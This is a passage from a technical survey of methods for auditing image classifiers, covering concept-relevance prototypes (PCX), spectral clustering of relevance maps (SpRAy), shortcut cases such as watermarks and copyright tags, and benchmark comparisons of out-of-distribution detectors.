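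Dreyer and colleagues found examples of this in ImageNet. A "tiger cat" is a striped domestic cat, but the class also contains many photographs of tigers, probably because the dataset's builders collected images by keyword search. In a ResNet-18, one prototype of the class shows tigers. If the network labels a new photograph of a tiger "tiger cat", the prediction is wrong but likely to count as typical.

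The class "Windsor tie" has many low-resolution training images, and a VGG-16 has learned to treat blur as evidence for a tie. When Dreyer and colleagues tested this network on pictures from an unrelated dataset, it labelled a blurry one "Windsor tie". The outlier score did not flag the prediction because the prototype also relies on blur. The difference vector could not have exposed the error either, since it shows only departures from the prototype.

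Correct predictions can also be outliers. The ResNet-18 correctly recognised an orange tiger cat asleep on a blanket with a jaguar pattern, but the prediction had a low likelihood under the mixture model. The nearest of the six prototypes in that test was the one showing tigers. The network had relied more than usual on cat-like and jaguar-like concepts, and the concept for a cat's eyes and head was weak because the eyes were closed. An auditor who rejected every outlier would reject this prediction but would probably accept the wrongly labelled tiger.

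The outlier score can help find a shortcut that the network uses rarely, but it becomes less useful as the shortcut becomes more common. If 1% of the training images of a class contain a watermark, predictions based on the watermark are likely to stand out. If 40% contain it, those predictions are normal for the class, so someone has to look at the prototypes and recognise that one is based on the watermark. The assignment formula can then pick out new predictions that follow this bad strategy, even though their likelihood is high. Dreyer and colleagues suggest attaching a warning to such predictions. Their example is the class "buckeye", a kind of chestnut, where one prototype shows whole trees and no chestnuts.

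## Spectral clustering of relevance maps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), an older method related to PCX, clusters heatmaps instead of concept relevance vectors. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) introduced it. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. Researchers in this field use his name for classifiers that rely on shortcuts.

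A later review, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), reduces SpRAy to three general steps: explain every prediction, normalise the explanations, and cluster them. PCX follows the same steps but uses a different kind of explanation and a different clustering algorithm.

### From heatmaps to clusters

SpRAy runs LRP down to the pixels for every image of a class. It then divides each heatmap into a 20 by 20 grid and adds up the relevance in each cell, which leaves 400 numbers per image. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.

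The next step is to build a graph with one node per heatmap, linking two nodes if either is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours. Lapuschkin and colleagues set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of images, which is about 7 for an ImageNet class of 1,300. The graph shows which heatmaps are close to each other, but not how far apart the rest are.

Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 otherwise. These numbers form a matrix $\mathbf{W}$. A diagonal matrix $\mathbf{D}$ holds the number of links of each node, and the graph Laplacian is $\mathbf{L} = \mathbf{D} - \mathbf{W}$. If we give every heatmap a number $f_i$, then, as von Luxburg shows in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007),

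$$\mathbf{f}^\top \mathbf{L}\,\mathbf{f} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2.$$

This sum is small when linked heatmaps are assigned similar numbers. The eigenvectors of $\mathbf{L}$ with the smallest eigenvalues are the lists of numbers that change least across links. If the graph has separate pieces, a list that is constant on each piece makes the sum zero, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of pieces.

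Suppose heatmaps 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to each other, and so are 4, 5 and 6. The eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros indicate two groups. If we add a link between 3 and 4, the graph becomes connected and the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The second eigenvalue is still close to zero, and its eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1). The signs separate the two groups, and the entries closest to zero belong to the two heatmaps that connect them.

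To choose the number of clusters, the auditor looks for the eigengap, the first large jump in the eigenvalues. Here the jump is from 0.44 to 3, which suggests two clusters. The auditor keeps that many eigenvectors, and each heatmap's entries in them become its coordinates in a new space, the spectral embedding, where k-means groups the heatmaps. Alternatively, a method such as t-SNE, which places similar items close together, produces a two-dimensional map for a person to inspect.

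Lapuschkin and colleagues actually use a normalised Laplacian, $\mathbf{D}^{-1/2}\mathbf{L}\mathbf{D}^{-1/2}$. Its eigenvalues always lie between 0 and 2, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.

The eigengap is a good guide when the clusters are well separated. *On Learning the Structure of Clusters in Graphs* (2022) describes proofs that k-means puts most nodes in the right cluster when a measure closely related to the eigengap is large enough. But von Luxburg gives an example with four overlapping groups in which the eigenvalues rise evenly, without a gap. The same may well happen with prediction strategies that share many features.

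### Horses and a copyright tag

The best-known result of SpRAy concerns PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that feeds a summary of many small edge measurements to a linear classifier. Its average precision on "horse" was 80.5%, almost the same as a neural network's 81.6%, so these scores did not indicate a problem.

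SpRAy found four clusters among the Fisher vector heatmaps for "horse":

- a horse and its rider
- a copyright tag in upright photographs
- a copyright tag in wide photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping

About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, in or near the bottom left corner. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers edited the tag out of a photograph, and it labelled a sports car "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of one. The network's heatmaps formed a single cluster, and so did the photographs, so the separate groups in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps reflected how that classifier used the images.

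The researchers already knew about the tag from reading heatmaps by hand, so this case shows only that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. In the same study, SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that nobody had noticed when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes. The researchers had made photographs square by padding them with repeated border pixels, which usually added plain blue strips to photographs of aeroplanes. In one cluster of "aeroplane" heatmaps, the network relied on these strips. Replacing them with random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score considerably.

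### Ranking a thousand classes

With 20 classes, a person can compare the eigenvalues of each class by eye. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, wanted to search ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they added a score that ranks classes by how clearly their clusters separate. It comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which looks for directions in which clusters are far apart compared with their own width. For a single direction, the ratio is

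$$\frac{\sum_k (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} (x_i - \mu_k)^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the position of heatmap $i$ in the spectral embedding, $\mu_k$ the mean of cluster $k$, and $\mu$ the mean of all heatmaps. Clusters at (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.9, 1, 1.1) have a ratio of 0.5/0.04, or 12.5. If each cluster is four times as wide, the ratio drops to 0.8. Anders and colleagues compute the separability for several numbers of clusters and average the results into a score $\tau$ for the class.

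The numerator does not weight clusters by size, which helps with rare shortcuts. If two clusters are equally large and a distance of 1 apart, the numerator is 0.5. If one contains only 1% of the images, the overall mean lies very close to the larger cluster, and the numerator rises to 0.98.

To test the ranking, Anders and colleagues looked for plausible shortcuts by hand in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, higher scores were quite reliably associated with shortcuts, so a high score is a reason to inspect a class. In the other two groups, the order was close to random, and a few of the lowest-scoring classes also contained shortcuts, so a low score doesn't rule them out. This is fairly weak support for the ranking, because the top group is small and the researchers' own judgement served as the ground truth.

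The clusters they found in a VGG-16 included these:

| ImageNet class | What the images in the cluster share |
|---|---|
| garbage truck | A watermark in the bottom left corner |
| carton | A watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, or one in Latin letters at the bottom right |
| stole | The head of a mannequin |
| jigsaw puzzle | The outlines of puzzle pieces |
| mountain bike | A grey border with a watermark |
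| laptop | The same laptop, rendered from the same angle |
| swimming trunks | A man's bare upper body |

The most clearly separated cluster isn't always the suspicious one. For "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most to the score showed valid swimming trunks, and the cluster showing bare upper bodies ranked third.

A distinct cluster doesn't prove that the shortcut has much influence on the classifier. When Anders and colleagues added the puzzle outlines to every validation image, the accuracy of a conventionally fine-tuned network fell sharply, although the outlines may also have hidden part of the picture. Adding the garbage truck watermark hardly changed the accuracy.

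### Why position matters

Heatmap clustering works best for shortcuts that stay in one place, because it compares heatmaps cell by cell. Suppose two photographs have the same watermark in opposite corners, and the watermark receives all the relevance in both. After normalisation, each heatmap has a 1 in one cell and zeros elsewhere, and the Euclidean distance between them is about 1.41. A third photograph's heatmap, with relevance spread evenly over 100 cells covering a horse, is only about 1.005 from either watermark heatmap. The nearest-neighbour graph would therefore link a watermark to the horse before linking it to the other watermark.

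The horse study shows a mild form of this problem. One copyright tag produced two clusters, probably because it fell in different cells in portrait and landscape photographs. The tag and the blue padding were favourable cases, since both stay near the edge of the image.

One solution is to align the images first. For example, *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) warps heatmaps of brain scans to a standard brain before clustering. Ordinary photographs can't be aligned this way because they have no common layout.

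Anders and colleagues instead applied SpRAy to relevances inside the network. When a watermark moves, the response to it moves to another position in the same channel. Summing the channel's relevance over positions, as PCX does, gives roughly the same number wherever the watermark is. The sum can still depend somewhat on position, because later layers may treat a feature differently in different places. Without the sum, clustering still compares relevances position by position, on a coarser grid than the input image.

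Latent relevances also help when two features overlap. For example, a background texture and a colour cast can cover the same pixels but affect different channels (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*).

The best layer for clustering depends on the shortcut. Anders and colleagues compared several layers for three classes. The "laptop" and "mountain bike" clusters separated best at the input, where the repeated laptop and the grey border look nearly identical from image to image. The "swimming trunks" clusters separated best at an intermediate layer, which makes sense because bodies vary in position and pose. An auditor who examines only one layer could miss shortcuts that separate better at another.

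### SpRAy and mixture models compared

Once SpRAy uses latent relevances, it can work on the same vectors as PCX, and the two methods then differ only in how they cluster them. *From Concepts to Prototypes* (Lapuschkin, 2024) lists several weaknesses of SpRAy: its parameters are "fidgety", it relies on mostly Euclidean distances with no connection to particular concepts or other classes, it struggles with large datasets, and it cannot process a single new prediction. Some of these criticisms have stronger mathematical support than others.

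His list leaves out cluster shape, where spectral clustering has an advantage. A Gaussian component is an ellipsoid, so a mixture needs several components to cover a curved cluster. Spectral clustering can follow the curve from neighbour to neighbour, and Delzer and Bender suggest that this may be why SpRAy uses it. This flexibility can also harm an audit. If the copyright tag's share of the relevance ranged continuously from 0 to 100%, every heatmap would have close neighbours on both sides. Spectral clustering would probably return one long cluster, while a mixture could place one prototype near each end.

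Spectral clustering also needs no covariance matrix, which should help with rare strategies. With seven neighbours per node, eight similar images can form a separate piece of the graph, as long as no other image has one of them among its nearest neighbours. However, Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy works poorly when groups are very unequal in size.

The complaint that spectral clustering has many parameters is fair, because the auditor has to choose the number of neighbours, the link weights, the Laplacian and the number of clusters. Von Luxburg warns that results can be quite sensitive to the graph and knows of no well-founded rule for building it. With too few neighbours, the graph breaks into fragments, and the algorithm returns these as clusters. But PCX also has more parameters than the number of prototypes, the only one Lapuschkin counts. Its mixture needs a covariance type and a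 regulariser, and both methods depend on the layer and the LRP rule. PCX lacks an equivalent of the eigengap to help choose the number of prototypes.

**Large datasets.** *Coarse-Grain Cluster Analysis of Tensors with Application to Climate Biome Identification* (2020) gives the computation for spectral clustering as proportional to $N^3$ for $N$ items, plus the computation for k-means. For one ImageNet class of 1,300 images, $N^3$ is about 2.2 billion. Fitting a Gaussian mixture to the same images, with eight full covariance matrices for 512 concepts, takes about 2.7 billion multiplications for the distances alone in one round of expectation-maximisation, so it does not obviously need less computation than spectral clustering.

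Lapuschkin's objection applies much more to clustering a whole dataset than to clustering each class separately. A full similarity matrix for all 1.3 million training images would have 1.7 trillion entries, whereas the computation in each round of fitting a mixture grows only in proportion to the number of images. A nearest-neighbour graph avoids most of the computation a full matrix needs, because nearly all the graph's entries are zero, and von Luxburg points to efficient methods for finding just the first few eigenvectors. Finding the neighbours still takes a lot of computation at that scale.

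Spectral clustering works with any symmetric, non-negative similarity measure, so the criticism about Euclidean distance applies only to common practice. The spectral embedding does lack a connection to concepts, because its coordinates describe a heatmap's place in the graph. A cluster centre at (0.9, −0.2) doesn't show how relevant fur or water was, and each class has its own graph, so coordinates for different classes are unrelated. In a mixture fitted to concept relevance vectors, each centre is a list of concept relevances.

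The auditor can get around this by averaging the original concept relevance vectors in each spectral cluster, which gives averages that are readable and comparable between classes. However, the average of a curved cluster may lie outside it, just as the centre of a ring is not on the ring. In that case the average would describe a strategy that the network never uses, so it is safer to show a few typical images from the cluster.

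**New predictions.** Lapuschkin's last point is that SpRAy fits and transforms the data in one step, so it can't place a prediction that arrives later. This is true of the standard software, but the mathematics allows an extension. For another normalised Laplacian, $\mathbf{D}^{-1}\mathbf{L}$, an eigenvector $\mathbf{u}$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies $\mathbf{D}^{-1}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{u} = (1-\lambda)\mathbf{u}$. Each entry is therefore the average of its neighbours' entries divided by $1-\lambda$, and we can apply the same rule to a new vector $\boldsymbol{\nu}$:

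$$u(\boldsymbol{\nu}) = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\;\frac{\sum_j w(\boldsymbol{\nu}, \boldsymbol{\nu}_j)\,u_j}{\sum_j w(\boldsymbol{\nu}, \boldsymbol{\nu}_j)}.$$

This is a form of the Nyström extension. In the example with six heatmaps and a connecting link, the second eigenvalue of this Laplacian is 0.20, and heatmaps 1 and 2 both have the entry 1 in its eigenvector. A new heatmap linked to those two gets the entry 1/0.80, or about 1.26 with the unrounded eigenvalue, and joins their cluster.

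The extension can assign a new prediction to a strategy, but it can't detect outliers. It averages the coordinates of the prediction's seven nearest neighbours, however far away they are, so a prediction unlike anything in the training set can still land in the middle of a cluster. Weights that shrink with distance don't solve this, because dividing by their sum cancels the overall decrease. The auditor could separately measure the distance to the nearest training vectors, but that score wouldn't use the spectral clusters.

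Another option is to fit a Gaussian to the concept relevance vectors of each spectral cluster. This gives a likelihood for new predictions, but it again requires a covariance matrix, which can't be estimated reliably from a cluster of a dozen images.

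## Benchmark measurements of prototypes and outlier scores

A prototype can look convincing to an auditor but describe the network poorly, so Dreyer and colleagues scored their prototypes on five measures that need no human judgement. They also tested whether an image's likelihood under the prototypes can be used to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are images from a different source or of a different kind than the training data. Later benchmarks mostly concern OOD detection, so there is less evidence about the prototypes themselves.

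### Five measures of a prototype

Dreyer and colleagues took a VGG-16, a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNet-B0 trained on ImageNet and computed prototypes in many layers of each. They used these measures:

- Faithfulness measures how much the concepts in a prototype affect the output. For each test image, the researchers find the nearest prototype, set its most relevant channels to zero one after another, and record the change in the class score. The result is the area under that curve, which is larger when the early deletions do more damage.
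- Stability is the cosine similarity between matching prototypes from different subsets of the training images.
- Sparseness measures how unevenly a prototype spreads its relevance over the concepts. It is low if the prototype, with all signs made positive, points in nearly the same direction as a vector of equal entries.
- Coverage is the share of held-out images that the method assigns to the right group, when the groups are eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat. Guessing would give 12.5%.
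- Outlier detection adds images from five more classes of the same family. The score is the AUC for telling them apart from the first eight, and guessing would give 50.

The benchmark measures faithfulness, stability and sparseness on 20 ImageNet classes. It measures coverage and outlier detection on seven families (terriers, working dogs, birds, fish, primates, cats and snakes), with seven random draws of classes from each. Half of the training images were used to build the prototypes and the other half for testing. The table lists scores averaged over layers for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order.

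| Measure | LRP, epsilon rule | LRP, composite | Activations, maximum | Activations, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 12.6 / 13.6 / 7.5 | 11.9 / 12.5 / 6.3 | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 |
| Stability | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 98.1 / 99.0 / 99.0 | 99.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 92.8 |
| Sparseness | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 | 21.0 / 22.8 / 14.0 | 7.1 / 4.9 / 9.8 | 11.4 / 12.2 / 24.0 |
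| Coverage | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 42.3 / 56.5 / 50.2 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 65.6 / 73.3 / 68.2 | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 |

Relevances do much better than activations on coverage and outlier detection. With the epsilon rule, coverage is 27 to 35 points higher than with max-pooled activations. The standard errors are at most half a point, too small to explain the gap. Outlier detection with activations is only slightly better than guessing when the outlier is an image from a related class. Deeper layers generally score higher, so an auditor who uses only the last convolutional layer should get better results than these averages.

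Activations produce more stable prototypes than relevances, with stability scores of 99 and 92, but this may be weak evidence of their quality because the two scores have very different baselines. Max-pooled activations have similar values in most channels, and any two such nearly flat vectors have a high cosine similarity. If the sparseness score is one minus the cosine with a flat vector, as its description suggests, a VGG-16 prototype made of max-pooled activations has a cosine of about 0.93 with that vector. Two such prototypes with nothing else in common would still have a similarity of about 0.93², or 86%. The corresponding figure for relevances is 40%, and it would be lower if the signs differed.

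The composite LRP rule also has high stability and low coverage. In the convolutional layers, it ignores negative contributions, which probably help to tell similar animals apart.

The differences in faithfulness are small. For VGG-16, relevances score 12.2 and max-pooled activations score 11.9. It is hard to judge how good either score is because the comparison has no baseline that deletes channels in random order. Such a baseline would also score well above zero, since it eventually deletes every channel.

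### Deleting and inserting concepts

The flood study by Heydari and colleagues includes a random baseline. They ranked the channels of two networks for 100 validation images, then deleted or inserted channels in that order and measured the change in the output score. They tested the last four convolutional layers of a PIDNet that marks flooded areas, and every eighth of the 136 convolutional layers in a YOLOv6 that detects cars.

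Ranking channels by activation was only slightly better than ranking them at random. LRP with the epsilon rule did clearly better, but so did plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which weights each channel by its average gradient. The experiment is good evidence for using the network's output to rank concepts, though not for LRP in particular.

The deletion test by Heydari and colleagues also supports the vectors more than the prototypes, because it deleted channels in the order of each image's own relevances, whereas Dreyer and colleagues used the order in the nearest prototype. A prototype averages over many images, which may blur the order and could be one reason the methods differ so little on faithfulness in the PCX paper.

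### Animal classes as stand-ins for strategies

Nobody has a list of the true strategies in a trained network, so classes stand in for strategies in the coverage test. For instance, "leopard" and "lynx" count as two known strategies within a larger group of cats. This makes the test objective, but two classes don't differ in the same way as two strategies for one class.

The same activations give different relevance vectors for different classes, as with the "dog" and "sheep" scores for one picture. In a ResNet-18, the class score is a weighted sum of the average activations in the last convolutional layer, plus a bias, so the relevance of a channel in that layer is its average activation times its weight for the class. One photograph could therefore be assigned to the "leopard" prototype when we explain "leopard" and to the "lynx" prototype when we explain "lynx".

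Dreyer and colleagues don't specify which class score they explain for a held-out image. If they explain the correct class, the relevance vector contains a strong hint about the answer. If they explain the predicted class, the vector contains the network's prediction, which is often right. Activation vectors have neither advantage, which may explain some of the gap in coverage.

Two strategies for the same class share the same weights. In the last layer of the ResNet-18, the relevance vectors for "carton" are, before normalisation, the average activations with each channel rescaled by a fixed weight. The rescaling can still help because it shrinks channels that don't matter for cartons. But the 66.5% coverage for animal classes doesn't measure how well the method would sort carton photographs by strategy. A closer test would be to train a network with eight species merged under one label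 and check whether the prototypes recover the species.

### More prototypes and better clustering

As the number of prototypes per class grows, coverage, outlier detection and sparseness improve, while stability falls. This is expected, since a prototype for a smaller group of images is more specific but is based on less data.

Faithfulness hardly changes with the number of prototypes if the test deletes all the concepts, but more prototypes improve it if the test deletes only the top 10%. A specific prototype seems to identify the few concepts that matter most for a given image better, while a broad one ranks the many minor concepts better. An auditor usually reads only the top few concepts, so the 10% test is probably closer to how people would use the prototypes.

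Dreyer and colleagues also compared Gaussian mixtures with k-means. To separate the effect of the covariance matrices from that of the centres, they included a version that uses the mixture's means as centres but measures Euclidean distance. The networks are in the same order as before.

| Method | Coverage | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, Euclidean distance | 55.7 / 62.8 / 66.9 | 69.0 / 76.7 / 77.6 |
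| Mixture means, Euclidean distance | 56.1 / 63.9 / 68.6 | 69.0 / 77.0 / 77.7 |
| Mixture, likelihood | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 |

The new centres add at most 1.7 points. The covariance matrices add as much as 2.7 points to coverage and 5.1 points to outlier detection, and they help outlier detection most when there are few prototypes. With many prototypes, the centres alone may describe the shape of the class.

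These gains are much smaller than the gap between relevances and activations. An auditor with too few images to estimate a covariance matrix would probably lose little by using k-means, at least for finding groups to inspect.

### Detecting images from other datasets

For the OOD tests, Dreyer and colleagues mixed ordinary test images with images from unrelated datasets, which mostly show scenes or textures. They scored each image by the log-likelihood for the predicted class or by the Euclidean distance to that class's prototype. They used the last convolutional layer and only one prototype per class, so the results don't show whether several prototypes would help.

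They compared PCX with three standard detectors. If $s_j$ is the network's score for class $j$, softmax confidence and Energy are

$$\max_k \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log \sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between class scores, while Energy also depends on their overall size. Scores of (10, 4) and (2, −4) both give a softmax confidence of 99.8%, but their Energy values are about 10 and 2. The third detector, Mahalanobis, usually fits one Gaussian per class to the activations, with a covariance matrix shared by all classes, and measures the distance to the nearest class mean.

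The table shows the mean AUC over three networks and four foreign datasets.

| Detector | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |
| PCX, Euclidean distance | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| PCX, likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |

PCX has the best average on the bird photographs of CUB-200, and Energy is slightly better on the other two datasets. Much of PCX's lead over Energy on CUB-200 comes from EfficientNet, where Energy averages 70.8 and does worse than guessing on one dataset of scenes. With only the VGG-16 and the ResNet-18, PCX averages 98.5 and Energy 95.7.

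The likelihood improves on the Euclidean distance by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, but by less than a point on the other two datasets, which have far fewer. This fits the expectation that covariance matrices help most when there are enough images to estimate them.

Energy and PCX use partly different information. PCX normalises each relevance vector, which removes the overall strength of the evidence, while Energy largely measures that strength. Combining them might therefore work better than using either alone.

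The ImageNet test is very easy. It covers only the first 50 classes, which are all fish, birds, amphibians or reptiles, and the foreign images include rooms, landscapes and close-ups of textures. Energy has an AUC of 99.8 on the Places365 scenes for all three networks. The task is much harder with all 1,000 classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.9 on a set of Places images for the best of 21 detectors on a ResNet-50.

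### Why the Mahalanobis baseline is weak

Mahalanobis is the baseline most similar to PCX, so its poor results look like strong evidence for using relevances. Its AUC is only 16.9 for a VGG-16 trained on birds and tested on LSUN scenes. An AUC that far below 50 means that Mahalanobis usually scores a scene as more like a typical bird than a real bird is.

A likely cause is the length of the activation vectors. For example, two classes might have their means at (10, 0) and (0, 10). A bird image that strongly activates the first channel, at (20, 0), is 10 from the nearest mean. An image of a room that barely activates either channel, at (1, 1), is only 9.1 away, so it counts as less of an outlier than the bird. If we scale every vector to length 1, including the means, the bird lies on its class mean and the room is 0.77 from the nearest one.

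*Mahalanobis++* (2025) identifies this problem and proposes the same remedy, scaling the activations to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians. This improves detection across network types, training methods and foreign datasets. PCX also normalises its vectors, but it divides by the sum of absolute values instead of the length. Part of PCX's lead over Mahalanobis may therefore come from normalisation.

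For two of the three networks, there is a mathematical reason to suspect this. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, the layer in question feeds the class scores through an average and one set of weights. Relevance is then just the average activation times a fixed weight for each channel. Rescaling the channels doesn't change a Mahalanobis distance, because the covariance matrix changes in a way that exactly compensates. If $\mathbf{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of weights, none of them zero, then

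$$(\mathbf{D}\boldsymbol{\Delta})^\top(\mathbf{D}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{D})^{-1}(\mathbf{D}\boldsymbol{\Delta}) = \boldsymbol{\Delta}^\top\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\Delta}.$$

So without normalisation and the regulariser, a single Gaussian would give the same distances for relevances as for average activations. PCX's advantage on these networks must come mainly from other choices, such as normalisation, separate covariance matrices for each class and restricting the score to the predicted class. The argument doesn't apply to VGG-16, which has several layers between the last convolution and the output, or to the Euclidean version of PCX. Running PCX on normalised activations would show how much the relevances contribute.

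### Harder tests and newer detectors

Current benchmarks use foreign images that are much more similar to the familiar ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues searched the ImageNet validation set for photographs that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. They found 655, including a photograph of an aquarium fish, the Denison barb, that was labeled "electric ray". Because these images come from the same collection as the familiar ones, a detector can't rely on differences in style or image quality.

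The researchers ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers. These are the AUCs of the most relevant detectors on three of them:

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 71.8 | 73.7 | 74.4 |
| Energy | 71.5 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 61.5 | 76.4 | 83.3 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 70.4 | 79.9 | 83.8 |

The ranking depends on the network. Plain Mahalanobis is worst on the ResNet-50, which was trained only on ImageNet, but much better than Energy on EVA02-L, which had much more pre-training. The PCX paper used small, older networks, so its comparison with Mahalanobis may not hold for newer ones.

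Even the best of these detectors would have limited practical use. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, every combination of classifier and detector also accepts at least 64.4% of the foreign ones. A vision-language model, which matches images to text, accepts 51% if it also compares each image with the names of about 19,600 similar categories outside ImageNet.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests 21 detectors on 56 differently trained ResNet-50s, and none of the detectors clusters relevances. Some detectors do use attributions, such as GAIA, which *GradPCA* (2025) describes as looking for disruptions in gradient-based attribution maps. But the evidence on how such methods compare with the standard ones comes from smaller tests.

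Of these detectors, NERO, the relevance-based detector for medical images, is the most similar to PCX. Chhetri and colleagues tested it on photographs of the digestive tract, with healthy landmarks as the familiar classes and mostly abnormal findings as the foreign ones. On the Kvasir-v2 dataset with a DeiT transformer, NERO had a lower AUC than Mahalanobis (92.7 against 94.5), but it accepted fewer foreign images at the 95% threshold (19.0% against 21.9%). On a second dataset, GastroVision, it outperformed all ten baselines with the DeiT, and with a ResNet-18 it came second to NECO.

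These results did not hold up in a follow-up with the same first author. Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, used other vision transformers and two new kinds of image:

| Detector | Digestive tract | Retinal scans | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 63.6 | 83.8 | 93.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.1 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| NERO | 76.6 | 76.8 | 74.4 |
| CAPS | 79.6 | 93.7 | 95.3 |

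NERO performs worse than Mahalanobis on all three datasets and has the lowest AUC of all 13 methods on tissue slides. CAPS, the follow-up's own method, uses concepts differently. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. For each class, it adds up the 20 most active directions, adds a small amount of the result to a new image's activations, and measures how much the class score rises. A familiar image already contains these concepts, so its score should change little. CAPS is best on the two larger datasets but not on the digestive tract images, where it had only 800 training images per class.

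It would be a mistake to treat NERO's weak results as results for PCX. NERO doesn't compute relevance for the predicted class alone. It starts from the outputs $\hat{y}_c$ of all classes and adds up

$$r_j = \sum_c \frac{a_j w_{jc}}{z_c}\,\hat{y}_c,$$

where $z_c$ is the total arriving at output $c$, including the bias. If $\hat{y}_c$ is the raw class score, it equals $z_c$ and cancels, which leaves the activation $a_j$ times a constant. The relevance of the bias would then be the same for every image. But Chhetri and colleagues report that the bias relevance distinguishes foreign images well, so their software probably starts from something else, such as softmax probabilities. In that case a $z_c$ close to zero would make the relevances unstable, since the formula has no $\varepsilon$.

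*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses attribution in another sense. It slightly changes the network's weights and compares how the outputs change for a new input and for trusted examples. On CIFAR-10, one version has an AUC of 93.9 for clearly different images and 85.2 for similar ones, while a simple detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images has 93.0 and 90.6. On CIFAR-100, the attribution method is again better for clearly different images (86.2 against 82.4) and worse for similar ones (76.9 against 80.2).

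Attribution-based detectors are competitive in some settings, but none of these tests shows a consistent advantage over good distance-based methods. An auditor who only needs to reject foreign images has little reason to choose PCX. Its main benefit is that auditors can inspect the concepts behind a score, even when the detector misses an image, as it did with the blurred picture labelled "Windsor tie".

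### What a classifier never learned

A better score may not be able to remove all of the difficulty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its own classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training did not require the network to tell dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUC of 53.7, hardly better than guessing.

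Relevances can't recover the missing information. The upper part of the network computes the class scores and their gradients from the activations alone. If a dog and a cat produce the same activations in a layer, they also have the same relevances there. The dog's concept relevance vector and explanation would then look like an ordinary cat's.

Relevances might make existing information easier to use. Li and colleagues reduced the activations of four ImageNet classifiers to a smaller number of principal components and chose the number that worked best for each foreign dataset. This raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average, so irrelevant features harm detection a lot. However, the best components for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others. Relevances also select features, but by how much they matter for the predicted class. This could remove distracting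 background or the feature that would have shown the image to be foreign.

### When the background is a shortcut

The out-of-distribution tests closest to an audit use images that contain a shortcut without the object. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) assembled five such tests in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In Waterbirds, for example, the familiar images show waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land, and the foreign images show similar backgrounds without a bird. In CelebA, the classes are hair colours, which correlate with gender, and the foreign images show bald men. Spurious ImageNet contains photographs of things like bird feeders and graffiti that classifiers consistently mistake for an ImageNet class.

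The paper also proposes SPROD, a detector that, like PCX, has several prototypes per class but works on activations. SPROD scales the activation vectors to length 1, computes the mean of each class, and assigns every training image to the nearest mean. Images assigned to the wrong class, such as waterbirds on land, are likely to lack the usual shortcut. SPROD makes separate prototypes for them, reassigns each image to the nearest prototype of its own class, and recomputes the means. An image's outlier score is its distance to the nearest prototype.

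These AUCs are for a ResNet-50 with the strongest shortcut in each dataset. UrbanCars has cars with misleading backgrounds and objects, and Animals MetaCoCo has 24 familiar animal classes.

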